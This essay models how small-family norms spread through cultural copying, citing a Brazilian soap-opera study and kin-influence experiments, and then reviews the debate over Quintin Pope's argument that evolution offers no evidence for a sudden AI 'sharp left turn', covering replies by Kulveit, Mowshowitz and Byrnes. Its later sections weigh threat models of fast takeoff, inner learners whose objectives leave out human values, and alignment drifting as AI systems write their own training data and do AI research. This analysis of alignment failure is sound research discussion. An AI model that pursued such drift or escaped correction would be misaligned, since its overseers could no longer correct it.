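Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman distinguished three routes of cultural transmission in a 1981 book. Vertical transmission runs from parents to children, oblique transmission from other adults to the young, and horizontal transmission between people of the same generation. Humans pass on their genes only vertically. A norm that reduces fertility spreads less by vertical transmission, because its carriers have fewer children to teach, but it can still become more common if enough other people adopt it through oblique or horizontal transmission.

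A simple model shows when this happens. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate. Suppose that people with a small-family norm have a fraction *s* fewer children than everyone else. Each child takes its norm from its parents with probability *v* and otherwise from some other adult, and children copy an adult with the small-family norm (1 + *b*) times as often as one without it. While the norm is rare, its share of the population changes each generation by this factor:

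growth factor = *v*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *v*)(1 + *b*) = 1 − *vs* + (1 − *v*)*b*

The term *vs* is what the norm loses because its carriers have fewer children, and (1 − *v*)*b* is what it gains from their prestige. The norm spreads if the gain is larger than the loss, which requires

*v* < *b*/(*b* + *s*)

If carriers have 30 per cent fewer children (*s* = 0.3) and other people's children are 20 per cent more likely to copy them (*b* = 0.2), the threshold is 0.4.

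| Chance of learning from parents (*v*) | Growth factor | Generations from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | Never |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | Never |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | Never |
| 0.3 | 1.05 | 94 |
| 0 | 1.20 | 25 |

If parents' influence falls from 0.5 to 0.3, a norm that was dying out begins to spread, without any change in people's genes or any increase in their intelligence. It spreads even though it reduces its carriers' number of children by as much as before.

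The last column shows how slowly this can happen if the odds (the number of people with the norm divided by the number without it) grow by the same factor every generation. To go from 1 per cent to 50 per cent, the odds must rise 99-fold, which takes 94 generations, or more than 2,000 years, at a factor of 1.05. The full model takes nearly 120 generations, because prestige brings less advantage as more of the other adults have the norm too. Crossing the threshold changes the direction in which a society is moving, but the change is so slow that hardly anyone would notice it for centuries.

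At a factor of 1.6, the norm would need about ten generations to spread. With *s* and *v* both at 0.3, children would have to copy its carriers almost twice as often as other adults. Even this is too slow to match the real fertility declines, which took three or four generations in most of Europe and less than one in Iran. If children learn a norm only once, from their elders, it could not have spread that fast unless it was already widespread or the copying bias was enormous.

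Adults must therefore have changed their own plans. If they learn from one another continually, the odds of holding a norm can grow every year instead of every generation. If those odds grew by 10 per cent a year, the norm would spread from 1 per cent to 50 per cent of the population in 48 years. But speed alone does not prove that adults learned from each other, because they all faced the same new schools and wages and could have changed their plans without copying anyone.

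Published models suggest further reasons for the routes of transmission to change. In Ihara and Feldman (2004), *Cultural niche construction and the evolution of small family size*, children inherit a general predisposition from their parents, which Colleran interprets as a preference for education. As this predisposition becomes more common, people learn more about family size from teachers and other adults and less from their parents. In the simple model above, this corresponds to schooling lowering *v*. If *v* fell steadily with attendance, from 0.5 when nobody went to school to 0.3 when everybody did, the small-family norm would become less common until half the population attended, and then spread. Ihara and Feldman assume that people with fewer children are more likely to reach influential positions, so their model also does not explain how that link arose.

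In *Cultural niche construction with application to fertility control*, Denton, Kendal and colleagues model acceptance of contraception as also spreading between peers. Colleran reports from an earlier version that this acceptance can spread despite strong natural selection against it if people learn enough from their peers and do not conform too much. In another model she describes, contact between groups can lead a less educated group to adopt small families from an educated neighbour earlier than it would have alone. This might explain why rural Hungary's birth rate fell at about the same time as industrial England's.

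### A trial in London and soap operas in Brazil

In 1877, a London court tried Charles Bradlaugh and Annie Besant for publishing a pamphlet on birth control, and newspapers across the British Empire covered the case. Research described by the online journal Public Discourse (2019) found that fertility fell suddenly among English-speaking settlers in Canada, and far less among their French-speaking neighbours. In South Africa, English speakers also had fewer children, while Dutch speakers changed less. The groups in each country shared much of the same economy, so the contrast suggests that the news spread through a shared language and adults acted on it. The contrast could also reflect other differences between the communities, such as religion.

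*Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) provides a better test. Brazilians had 6.3 children per woman in 1960 and 2.3 in 2000, without any government programme to reduce births. Over the same period, most of the country began watching novelas, the evening soap operas made by the Globo network. Of the leading female characters aged 50 or under in 115 novelas, 72 per cent had no children and 21 per cent had one. Nobody seems to have intended the small families as a lesson. The plots usually followed four or five families, and writers kept them small partly to limit the number of characters, according to the 2008 draft by La Ferrara and colleagues.

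Globo's signal spread from 4 of Brazil's 3,659 census areas in 1970 to 3,147 in 1991. La Ferrara and colleagues used the 1991 census to work out the years in which each woman in a large sample had given birth. They then checked whether births fell in an area once the signal arrived, compared with areas without it at the time. They allowed for permanent differences between areas, the national trend, and each woman's age, religion, wealth and existing children.

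The signal reduced a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.5 percentage points, or 5 per cent of the average, according to the published figures quoted in Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012). That is five fewer births a year among a thousand women who would otherwise have had about a hundred. An extra 1.6 years of schooling had a similar effect. In the draft, the change was largest among women aged 35 to 44 and negligible among those under 25, so women were stopping having children earlier rather than delaying their first.

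Globo reached richer areas first, which might have produced a false result. But La Ferrara and colleagues found that births did not begin to fall until the signal arrived, and that Globo's future arrival did not predict current fertility. Politicians had also handed out many broadcasting licences as favours, which had little to do with birth rates.

Several details suggest that the stories themselves affected fertility, not just the time spent watching television. A rival network that relied on programmes from Mexico and the United States had no significant effect. Fertility fell more after novelas about people rising in society, and more among women close in age to the heroine. Parents also took baby names from the novelas. In areas with the signal, the chance that the twenty most popular baby names included one from that year's novelas was 33 per cent, compared with 8.5 per cent in areas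 without it.

The experiment is good evidence that adults change their family plans in response to people they admire, including fictional characters. But Conversable Economist attributes only about 7 per cent of the decline to television, so the experiment does not show that such copying caused most of it. Other kinds of copying may explain some of the rest. Colleran says studies of who influences whom in the spread of contraception have given mixed results, with stronger signs of cultural transmission in populations where the decline is well advanced.

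### Losing the influence of relatives

Newson and colleagues argue that people encourage choices that favour reproduction slightly more when talking to relatives, because they have a genetic stake in their relatives' children. In a village full of kin, these conversations maintain a norm of raising as many children as the family can support. When people move to a city for work, they talk mostly to non-relatives, and the norm gradually erodes.

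To test the idea, Newson and colleagues asked 379 women to read a story in which a childless woman called Nicola wonders whether to have a baby. She asks her mother for advice in half of the stories and an older friend in the other half. The participants wrote the older woman's reply and then gave their own opinion. When Nicola's husband was dying and she would have to raise the child alone, the odds of favouring pregnancy were about a quarter as high among participants who had written as the mother as among those who had written as the friend. When the circumstances were easy, those writing as the mother seemed keener on pregnancy, but the difference could have been due to chance.

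This is weak support because the hypothesis concerns what relatives tell each other, but the significant difference appeared only in the participants' private opinions, not in the replies they wrote. Social norms also had a much stronger effect than the relationship did. Outside the laboratory, Mathews and Sear found that British women with more relatives in their close social network were more likely to have a first child at every age. But women who want children may stay close to their families for that reason, and Colleran notes that the effects of kin on fertility vary widely between societies.

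In the model by Newson and colleagues, a young person learns from one relative, with weight *A*, and one non-relative, with weight 1 − *A*. Relatives are biased towards the high-fertility norm and non-relatives against it. If the two biases are equally strong and natural selection plays no part, the share of people with the high-fertility norm eventually settles at *A*. A fall in kin influence from 0.9 to 0.2 would lower that share from 90 to 20 per cent, even if both biases were tiny. But tiny biases act slowly, and even if each were 10 per cent, the population would take between six and seven generations to get halfway to the new level. The loss of kin influence might explain why resistance to small families weakened, but it could not by itself produce a decline as fast as Iran's.

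### Hanson on cultural drift

Hanson has recently asked why societies have not corrected the fall in births. According to the post *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, he thinks competition between whole cultures used to remove harmful norms. A society that adopted a harmful custom shrank or was conquered, while its neighbours survived. Over the past few centuries the number of separate cultures has fallen sharply, and famine and war destroy fewer of them. Hanson writes, in a passage quoted by a reader of Overcoming Bias, that hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones and then to a single elite world culture. In his account, activists also push for rapid changes that have little to do with survival. The main selection pressure left comes from differences in fertility, which take centuries to have an effect.

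Suppose each culture has an even chance of adopting some harmful norm. Among a thousand isolated cultures, about five hundred will avoid it and can replace the others. If there is only one culture, it has the same even chance of adopting the norm, but no other culture can replace it if it does.

The name "drift" causes some confusion, and Overcoming Bias readers have argued about it. In genetics, drift is random change with no preferred direction. But fertility fell in almost every country and rarely rose for long, so something must have pushed it down. Hanson's argument explains why nothing stopped the fall, but prestige or some other bias is needed to explain why fertility fell rather than rose. His assumption that competition between cultures would have favoured large families is also open to doubt. Colleran raises the possibility that small families help a society in such competition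 by making it richer for a time and by attracting imitators.

In the comments on another Overcoming Bias post, one reader objects that some trends are self-limiting, because people who sterilise themselves before having children will pass on little of their culture. That would be true if children learned only from their parents, but a childless teacher or television writer can still pass on a great deal. In the simple model, learning only from parents is the case where *v* equals 1 and the norm loses 30 per cent of its share each generation.

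### Do genes keep culture on a leash?

The biologist E. O. Wilson wrote that genes hold culture on a leash. Newson and colleagues trace the argument for this to his work with Charles Lumsden and to Tooby and Cosmides. It holds that selection would have favoured people who resisted any norm that reduced their reproduction, because an animal that easily let its rivals shape its behaviour would leave few descendants. Culture's influence clearly does have limits, since no society has persuaded all its members to be celibate, and parents almost everywhere care intensely about the children they do have.

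But selection could produce resistance only to dangers that people had met often. Foragers might well have evolved to distrust a rival who told them to give up sex, but nothing in their past would have prepared them to distrust an invitation to attend university. Newson and colleagues add that human mothers have always needed help with their children, which gave them good reason to go along with the group's expectations. Among close relatives, those expectations mostly served fitness. On this view, living among relatives was partly what kept culture in line with fitness, and this influence weakened when people moved away.

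Groups such as the Amish and the Hutterites have kept large families within rich, low-fertility societies, and are sometimes offered as proof that high fertility will win in the end. Richerson and Boyd, whom Hanson quotes, attribute this exception to customs that block the usual channels of outside influence, such as professional careers. These groups resist small families mainly by teaching their own children and limiting what outsiders can teach them, which does not require any genetic resistance to the surrounding culture.

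High-fertility groups might still become a majority. If a group that makes up one person in a thousand doubled every generation while everyone else's numbers stayed constant, it would reach half the population in about ten generations, or about fifteen if a fifth of its children left each time. The simple model also allows for a lasting minority. With *v* = 0.3, the small-family norm stops spreading at 83 per cent, because its carriers are then mostly competing with each other for imitators while the remaining large families still have more children. In a model by Martin Kolk and colleagues that Colleran describes, high fertility eventually takes over if children reliably inherit their parents' preferences, but low fertility can last if children often depart from those preferences and people keep inventing new ways of life that favour small families. Any correction by selection would take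 centuries, much longer than the decades over which fertility fell.

### Which mechanisms change what people want

None of these mechanisms requires inherited drives to change. When contraception or a misleading cue lowers fertility, learned values can stay the same too. A couple may still want sex, comfort and respect, but pursuing them no longer produces six children. Soares describes this kind of break between behaviour and fitness when he writes about condoms.

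Copying can also change what people want. The desire to resemble admired people is old, but it can give someone a new wish for two children, or for a career that leaves time for only two. The loss of kin influence and Hanson's drift change learned values in the same way. But a viewer in Brazil might have wanted a small family all along and learned from television that respectable women had them, which would have changed her beliefs but not her wishes. Demographers call that social learning, and distinguish it from social influence, in which people yield to pressure or authority. The baby names suggest that viewers identified with the characters as well as learning from them, but La Ferrara and colleagues could not directly observe what viewers wanted or believed.

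If new options alone had lowered fertility, removing them should bring large families back permanently. In 1966, Romania's government banned most abortions, the country's main method of birth control, and made contraceptives hard to obtain. The birth rate nearly doubled the following year, but then fell for most of the next decade and a half, with the ban still in force, as couples found other ways to have the small families they wanted.

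## Whether the cause of the human jump exists in machine learning

People could copy the small families they saw among their neighbours and on television because humans learn so much from one another. The same capacity may explain why human ability grew so quickly, which raises the question of whether AI could make a similar jump. Pope argued in 2023 that the cause of the human jump would not produce one in AI. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, awarded his essay first prize in a contest on views about AI, and much of the later debate responds to the essay.

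### Brains that learn fast and then die

Pope begins with an ordinary animal species. Nearly all of the learning happens in the animals' brains during their lives, and what they learn is lost when they die. Their offspring inherit only genes, which selection has barely changed in one generation.

Humans pass on part of what they learn through culture, so each generation starts with better lessons than the last. On this account, the human jump didn't require a sudden improvement in the brain. Brains had been learning quickly for millions of years, but what they learned was lost until humans began to pass some of it on. Pope thinks ancestral brains improved smoothly, and that this didn't matter much until the improvements could add up.

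He estimates the effect with a short calculation. Suppose a brain adjusts itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years:

updates per generation = 2 × (seconds in 20 years) ≈ 1.2 billion

Natural selection makes one adjustment in the same time. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the permanent stock of culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. The one in 10,000 is a guess, but the conclusion can absorb a large error in it:

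| Share of learning that lasts | Lasting updates per generation |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 12.6 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 126,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,260 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1.3 |

A bigger problem is that a brain update and a generation of selection aren't equivalent units. One brain update might record where somebody left a bag, whereas one generation of selection tests every variant in a population over whole lifetimes. Pope thinks a brain update probably captures more information than a generation of selection, but he doesn't measure either. By one simple count, letting half of each generation breed conveys one bit, a single yes or no. Counts that include sexual reproduction's ability to test many genes at once can reach thousands of bits. If a brain update is also worth one bit, 126,000 lasting updates hold 126,000 bits, or about 2,600 words of English text. Compared with selection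 at 1,000 bits per generation, culture would still have a large lead, but by a factor of about 126 rather than 100,000.

The archaeological record also fits badly with the idea that culture brought such a large speed-up as soon as it began. Toolmaking changed little between 1.8 million and 600,000 years ago, although hominins already had fast-learning brains and at least some ability to pass on skills. Pope's figure is best read as an estimate of how fast culture could develop once new knowledge was reliably passed on, and it doesn't explain what made that transmission reliable.

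### Landmines for hubcaps

For an AI developer to repeat the human jump by the same mechanism, Pope argues, three things would have to be true:

1. The developer deliberately builds an inner learner whose objective leaves out human values.
2. The inner learner gets roughly billions of times as much optimisation as the outer process.
3. The inner learner runs freely, without supervision, limits or corrections.

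Optimisation here means finding improvements and storing them, and researchers often measure it roughly by the amount of computing used. In humans, the inner learner is the brain, and its objective is the mixture of surprise, pleasure and pain that drives learning, none of which measures genetic fitness. Pope explains in the comments on his essay that a brain could not learn from fitness itself, because a person's fitness shows up only in descendants, decades after the actions that produced them. The brain had to rely on proxy drives instead. Developers, by contrast, can reward an AI directly for something close to what they want.

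In a story Pope tells, engineers are trying to build strong, reliable cars, and somebody warns them that cars made by a firm called EVO-Inc. sometimes exploded. The engineers discover that insane space clowns run EVO-Inc. and fit landmines in place of hubcaps. Other carmakers should still worry about fuel tanks catching fire, but studying EVO-Inc.'s explosions won't help them prevent that. It might lead them to put armour between the driver and the wheels, which does nothing about fuel. Pope thinks AI developers who study evolution for warnings make the same mistake.

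Pope's evidence that modern training has no landmines is how it uses computing. Researchers have tried training with one learning loop inside another. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times as much computing on the inner loop as on the outer one, and later work performed about as well with almost none of the inner computing. For GPT-4, OpenAI tuned its methods on models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing than the final one. Pope doubts that all this tuning used as much computing as the final training run.

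Developers usually train a new model from scratch, which discards the computing used to train earlier ones. But each leading model uses far more computing than its predecessor. If every model uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on, or one ninth of the newest model's total. A developer who could recover all of it would gain only 11 per cent, which is nothing like the reserve that culture opened up.

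This argument concerns a leap in ability. It does not address the version of the warning in which ability climbs smoothly, and it cannot explain the timing of the human break with fitness, which came long after cumulative culture began. (Pope has a separate argument about that break, which is that people raised in modern surroundings are more like new training runs than like old systems in a new place.)

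### Two routes that remain open

Pope thinks a fast takeoff in AI is possible, and he describes two ways it could happen. AI systems could do AI research, and progress would then speed up sharply at about the time they began contributing more than humans. They could also gather their own training data, as when a bioengineering system runs experiments in quick succession and learns from the results. He expects both to be less abrupt than the human jump, because neither would suddenly introduce a learning process thousands of times faster than the one before. He also thinks they would be easier to manage, since developers can already experiment with early versions of each.

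Pope lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability to judge whether AI research by AIs would undo alignment. He expects no catastrophic conflict in any of the 88 pairings. For example, giving a model a searchable database would upset some settings in its training from human feedback, but ordinary engineering would fix them. He makes an exception for techniques that examine a network's internal workings, because these depend on how the network is built. A commenter on Pope's essay replied that the items on both lists are fairly modest. Harder alignment problems may need more elaborate techniques, which could break more easily when the system changes.

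Pope worries more about data-gathering. Current models get their values mostly from their training data, so a model that keeps choosing or writing that data could drift away from human values through unplanned feedback. He still thinks the risk is manageable, because training a model to do something mainly makes it do similar things in similar situations.

### Were animals already passing on what they learned?

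Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects in *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* (2023) that death never erased everything, since animals teach their young and let them watch, mothers pass on useful microbes, and beavers leave dams behind. He relies most on mirror neurons, cells that fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another monkey perform it. They make up about 10 per cent of the neurons in two regions of the monkey brain, which he takes as a sign that monkeys could copy a great deal from their parents. He argues that if so many species had found ways round the genetic bottleneck, it would be odd for such a huge advantage to go unused.

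The mirror neurons are weak support, because monkeys have them and are still poor imitators, and some psychologists think the cells acquire their properties through ordinary learning instead of having evolved for copying. But animals do have other channels, as Pope accepted. He replied that these are saturated, meaning that they give each generation a fixed advantage over what it would have from genes alone, whereas human culture gives each generation more than the last.

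A toy model shows the difference. Suppose each generation keeps a fraction *r* of what its parents knew and discovers an amount *d* for itself:

knowledge now = *r* × (parents' knowledge) + *d*

If *r* is less than 1, knowledge stops growing when losses equal discoveries, at a level of *d*/(1 − *r*).

| Fraction kept (*r*) | Where knowledge levels off |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × *d* |
| 0.5 | 2 × *d* |
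| 0.9 | 10 × *d* |
| 0.99 | 100 × *d* |
| 1 | No limit |

If each generation of a species keeps half of its parents' knowledge, the species' knowledge levels off at twice what one generation can discover. A modest improvement in copying raises that limit far more when retention is already high than when it is low. Pope's argument therefore only requires that humans crossed into the range where very little knowledge is lost, even if animals also pass some on. Cannell made a similar point under Kulveit's post, writing that a species takes off only if it transmits enough new knowledge to outweigh what is lost when its members die.

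Kulveit's objection has more force on the separate question of what pushed humans into that region. He denies that animals were short of capacity. They may have passed on little because there was little worth passing on, or because their young could not absorb more. He compares the change to plugging a modem into an old telephone line. The line could always carry far more than a voice call, and a better code suddenly makes use of that capacity, as symbolic language might have done. To show how abrupt such a change could be, he imagines a world in which repeating one exact string of 128 bits casts a spell that raises fitness by 50 per cent. Creatures there might have all the brainpower and memory they needed but gain nothing until one of them happened to find the string.

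Kulveit also suggests that culture was a second evolutionary search, in which ideas that spread well from brain to brain survive, whether or not anybody understands why they work. An idea, like an infection, keeps spreading only if each carrier passes it to more than one other person on average. Once enough ideas passed that threshold, the search ran much faster than genetic evolution and led to fire, trade and better languages. Pope treats culture as more and better training data for brains. If Kulveit is right, culture was instead a new process with its own direction, and nobody could have predicted it by comparing amounts of computing.

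The evidence for a single lucky discovery is poor. Toolmaking and teaching both changed gradually, and the independent origins of farming suggest that conditions had become favourable. Neither this evidence nor comparisons with living apes settle how language began or whether it arrived quickly. One reader cited tests from a book by Henrich in which young children beat young chimpanzees only when they could solve the task by imitation. Kulveit answers that culture has been reshaping human genes for about ten thousand generations, so children's present talent for imitation may be a result of the takeoff rather than its cause. Similarly, chihuahuas are more docile than wolves, but docility is not what set their ancestors apart from other wolves.

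Another of Pope's readers asked how much each species could achieve if parents passed on everything they knew perfectly. The reader guessed that meerkats would still live like normal meerkats and do perhaps 30 per cent better at it. Pope's account requires that the limit on what a brain could do with unlimited inherited knowledge rose smoothly over human evolution. The limit may instead have jumped, and nobody has a way to measure it.

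Uncertainty about the cause does not help Soares much. Kulveit says he is sceptical of anyone who draws strong conclusions about AI from human evolution, including that progress will be sudden. He argues that Pope cannot rule out the analogy, because Pope's argument applies only if we understand what happened.

### Whether an explained case still counts

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, makes a different complaint in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023). He argues that if civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years and people consciously pursued genetic fitness, anybody worried about AI would find that reassuring. If that history would have lowered the odds of a sharp left turn, our actual history must raise them.

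Pope replied underneath with an argument from probability. Let *G* be the claim that learning systems in general tend to make sudden jumps. Evidence changes the odds of *G* by this rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of a human jump if *G* is true) / (chance of a human jump if *G* is false)

Soares, as Pope reads him, thinks the human jump would have been very unlikely without some general tendency, so the jump is strong evidence for one. Pope thinks a jump was nearly certain either way, because so much learning was lost between generations during evolution. The likelihood ratio is then about 1, and the jump leaves the odds of a general tendency about the same.

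The rule is correct, and so is Mowshowitz's point about the reassuring history, so the disagreement must be about the numbers. Suppose someone initially gives *G* a 10 per cent chance. If a jump was certain with or without *G*, that chance stays at 10 per cent. If a jump was half as likely without *G*, the chance rises to 18 per cent, and if a tenth as likely, to 53 per cent. Pope told Mowshowitz that the reassuring history is close to impossible and would contradict nearly all of his own ideas about how learning systems improve. That is a lot of confidence to place in an explanation devised after the event. Many species have had fast-learning brains and some ability to copy their parents, and almost none of them made a similar jump. A modest update towards *G* seems more reasonable than none, though it rests on a single case.

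Mowshowitz also criticises the three conditions. He does not see why an inner learner has to be deliberate or obvious to be dangerous, or why it needs a billions-fold advantage over the outer process when it only has to be better at what matters. Pope answered that he was listing what would reproduce the *human* jump, and that AI systems could still go wrong in other ways. This is a fair defence of the list, but it means that a developer who does not meet the conditions has avoided only one kind of failure and may still face others.

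The two remaining routes are AI research done by AIs and training data written by AIs. Mowshowitz sees more resemblance to culture in these than Pope does. He compares the first to people working out better ways to teach other people, and the second to people writing books for their children to learn from. Pope considers the resemblance low for AI research, because humans have never been able to redesign their own brains, and moderate for training data.

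### Copying is only one ingredient

Byrnes also rejects the usual analogy with evolution, but he thinks Pope's account of how knowledge grows is incomplete. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he lists three ingredients: people generate and share ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them. He thinks Pope writes about the sharing and neglects the rest.

Henrich's model of Tasmania supports him, because in it, skill accumulates only if learners copy the best practitioner. If they chose whom to copy at random, each generation would be less skilled than the last, however much it passed on and however quickly, because mistakes would spread as readily as discoveries.

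Byrnes's example of all three ingredients is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics without having received any new data. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, also improved without outside data by playing against itself, because the winner of each game could always be determined from the rules. Mathematicians built their subject long before computers could check proofs. They relied on a sense of whether ideas fit together, which Byrnes calls discernment and which can improve with practice. People use the same faculty in law, business and military strategy, where there is no automatic way to check whether an answer is right.

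Pope had described part of this himself. He wrote that a system can improve itself if it is better at judging outputs than at producing good ones. It can produce many outputs, keep the best and train on them, until it reaches the limit of its judgement. Byrnes proposed that somebody would eventually get this kind of learning to work stably in a general system, and that progress might then be very fast, since AlphaZero went from nothing to superhuman play within days. Another commenter doubted that it would arrive more suddenly than other advances, because early versions would probably work badly and cost more than ordinary training, and researchers would improve them gradually.

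Byrnes also argued that Pope's conditions could hold for the world as a whole if some developers ignored safety. Pope replied that no developer would suddenly get between 100,000 and a billion times as much computing as any before it. Byrnes called this a strawman because, although the size of the computing reserve matters to Pope's explanation of humans, a better algorithm can produce a qualitatively new AI system without any such increase. Pope accepted that jumps from other sources were more likely but maintained that evolution was no evidence for them.

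### Long reasoning and the inner loop

Pope wrote when developers trained chatbots mainly to predict text. Since late 2024, they have relied much more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results. A model reasons at length in writing about a mathematics or programming problem, a program checks the answer, and gradient descent strengthens whatever led to correct answers. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said this stage of training was on the same scale as the original training to predict text.

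A commenter on Pope's essay asked whether very long reasoning by a model now comes close to meeting his conditions, with the reasoning as the inner learner and the weight changes as the outer process. Another replied that developers can adjust the weights in response to the reasoning as well as the result, whereas natural selection could never adjust an animal's genes in response to its experiences. A model also keeps its knowledge of human values from one problem to the next, while every newborn brain has to start again.

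The condition about objectives is closer to being met now than in 2023. A reward for passing a programmer's tests includes nothing about honesty or kindness, and an AI may spend much of its training on rewards like that. But the same model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and developers add other training that rewards behaviour people approve of. No leading developer has trained a blank system only on an objective with no human content.

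The condition about optimisation is still false if optimisation is measured by the amount of computing. Models read and write text in tokens, chunks about the size of a short word. In a common approximation, writing a token takes one pass through the network, and training on it takes as much computing as three passes. If a developer trains on everything the model wrote, the outer process uses about three times as much computing as the inner one. If the developer keeps only a tenth of the attempts, the inner process uses about three times as much as the outer. Both ratios are far from billions to one, so this premise of Pope's has held up well.

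Counting steps gives a less reassuring answer. If a model writes 50,000 tokens before its weights change, it takes 50,000 inner steps for one outer step, about 1/25,000 of Pope's figure for a brain. An agent, an AI that carries out a long task with little help, might write ten million tokens on one job, which would cut the gap to a factor of about 126. Tokens and brain updates are no easier to compare than brain updates and generations, but the ratio of inner to outer steps is moving towards the human one.

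Feedback has also become sparser as training relies more on reinforcement learning. Text prediction grades a model on every token, so 50,000 tokens bring 50,000 corrections. When a program checks only the final answer, the model gets one grade, right or wrong, for the same amount of text. Many different habits of reasoning can earn the same grade, so heavy reinforcement learning resembles natural selection in a way that Pope's 2023 comparison did not need to address. Some developers also grade intermediate steps, which makes feedback denser again.

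### What AI systems remember

Kulveit ended his reply with a test in which a user explains something new to GPT-4, then opens a new chat and asks about it. In 2023, the explanation did not carry over to the new chat. Pope had written that AI developers had already found and applied the equivalent of the human jump. That was true of training, where they put their computing into one large run, but what a model learned in a conversation was still lost when the conversation ended.

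The test often gives a different result now. In 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations, and agents that write software commonly keep files of notes and reread them when they resume work. The weights don't change. The system fetches saved text and places it in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. A series of sessions is rather like a series of people with identical brains, each of whom starts by reading the previous one's notebook. This is the closest thing in current AI to the bottleneck in Pope's story, and developers are widening it.

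How much could be gained from this depends on how much learning is wasted. One reader's summary of Pope's argument relied on the fact that using models took far less computing than training them, though the reader noted that this might change. Long reasoning and long-running agents have since increased the computing spent on use. If use came to take ten times as much computing as training, and none of it were wasted, the total that contributes to lasting knowledge would grow by a factor of eleven, compared with Pope's factor of 100,000 for humans. This comparison may make Pope's argument look stronger than it is, because an hour of real work in a company can contain information that no amount of old text does. Still, a factor of eleven is too small to repeat the human case.

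Notes also have the weakness that Byrnes pointed to, which is that somebody has to remove the bad ones. A healthy science removes its errors from later textbooks, but an agent that trusts its own mistaken note may repeat the mistake in every later session. In the toy model, a high *r* preserves errors and discoveries equally well. Notes are also limited to what a model can write down and later use, and some skills, such as playing the violin well, can't be learned just by reading about someone else's practice.

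Continual learning would go further by changing the weights as a system gains experience. The main obstacle is that networks trained on new material tend to lose some of what they had learned. In a narrow version of this, Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported in September 2025 that it was retraining the model behind its typing suggestions on users' reactions and releasing new versions several times a day. As far as their developers have disclosed, the leading general-purpose models still learn mostly in separate training runs, with a new release every few months. A stable method of continual learning is probably the most likely source of a jump resembling Pope's, because AI systems would then train as they were used. The computing reserve behind such a jump would be modest, though, compared with the one behind the human jump.

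In January 2025, Byrnes judged that no publicly available model combined his three ingredients to any significant degree, and warned that this might not last. His judgement is now much less true of mathematics, where AI systems have since produced original proofs. A computer can check many of them, and a proved result stays available for the next attempt. Progress is harder to confirm in strategy or philosophy, where the only checks are the judgement of the model and its users. Pope's description of AI systems as learners that already have culture therefore fits some subjects much better than others.

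### Models that train and design other models

Developers now routinely use one model to train another. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained largely by reinforcement learning, and used about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 to train six smaller models. The smaller models gained much of R1's reasoning skill without repeating its long trial and error. This is cultural transmission in almost the sense Pope meant, and the route to fast takeoff he considered riskier. One commenter on Pope's essay expected it to produce mostly gradual progress. If every model already filters or writes data for the next, the commenter argued, no single step will release a large backlog of improvements, and that has been a reasonable description so far.

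AI research by AI systems has also moved from forecast to practice. They write code for the companies that develop them, run experiments and help to analyse the results, although people still set most of the goals. How fast this can go depends on what the systems have to wait for. A commenter gave the example of a training experiment that takes three weeks. A human spends a week designing it and has a 50 per cent chance of success, while an AI spends an hour and has a 75 per cent chance:

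human: 50% / 28 days = 1.8% per day

AI: 75% / 21 days = 3.6% per day

If the AI does a week's thinking in an hour and makes better choices, research goes only twice as fast. If it also found a way to learn the same thing from a three-day experiment, research would go 14 times as fast. Mowshowitz expects many such delays to disappear one after another. He thinks a takeoff lasting a few years would still be a sharp turn compared with an industrial age of centuries and an agricultural age of millennia.

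Pope was calm about this route because, he argued, alignment techniques had survived every advance made by human researchers and so should survive the same kind of advance made faster. That argument depends on the advances remaining the same in kind and on people having time to notice when a technique stops working.

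## Whether continued correction would have prevented the break

An AI developer who notices that a system has gone wrong can retrain it. Critics of the evolutionary analogy say that humans had no such correction, because evolution shaped their drives for one way of life and gave them no ongoing training signal when they moved to another. This could mean that natural selection had stopped acting on humans, that modern people learned their values afresh in modern surroundings, or that evolution could not foresee trouble and step in. These claims are not equally true, and they have different consequences for AI.

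### Selection is still acting

Natural selection never stopped. It used to depend largely on who survived childhood, but as *The Biodemography of Fertility* explains, child mortality has fallen, so selection now depends more on whether people have children and how many. If people who badly want children have more of them, and that wish is partly genetic, it should become more common.

Geneticists estimate how fast a trait changes with the breeder's equation:

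change per generation = heritability × selection differential

Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a trait that comes from genes whose effects parents pass on. The selection differential is how far the parents of the next generation differ from the average person in that trait, counting each parent once per child. When the trait is family size, the differential equals the variance in family size divided by the mean.

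Suppose people in a rich country have 1.6 children on average, with a variance of 1.5. Larger families supply more of the next generation, so the average child comes from a family of 1.6 + 1.5/1.6, or about 2.54 children. The selection differential is the difference between 2.54 and 1.6, or 0.94. If heritability is 0.1, the next generation inherits a tenth of that difference and averages about 1.69 children.

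| Heritability | Rise in children per person, each generation | Generations to get from 1.6 to 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 5.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.23 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 1.1 |

At a heritability of 0.1, recovery takes about 150 years. In practice it takes a little longer, because the selection differential shrinks as the mean rises.

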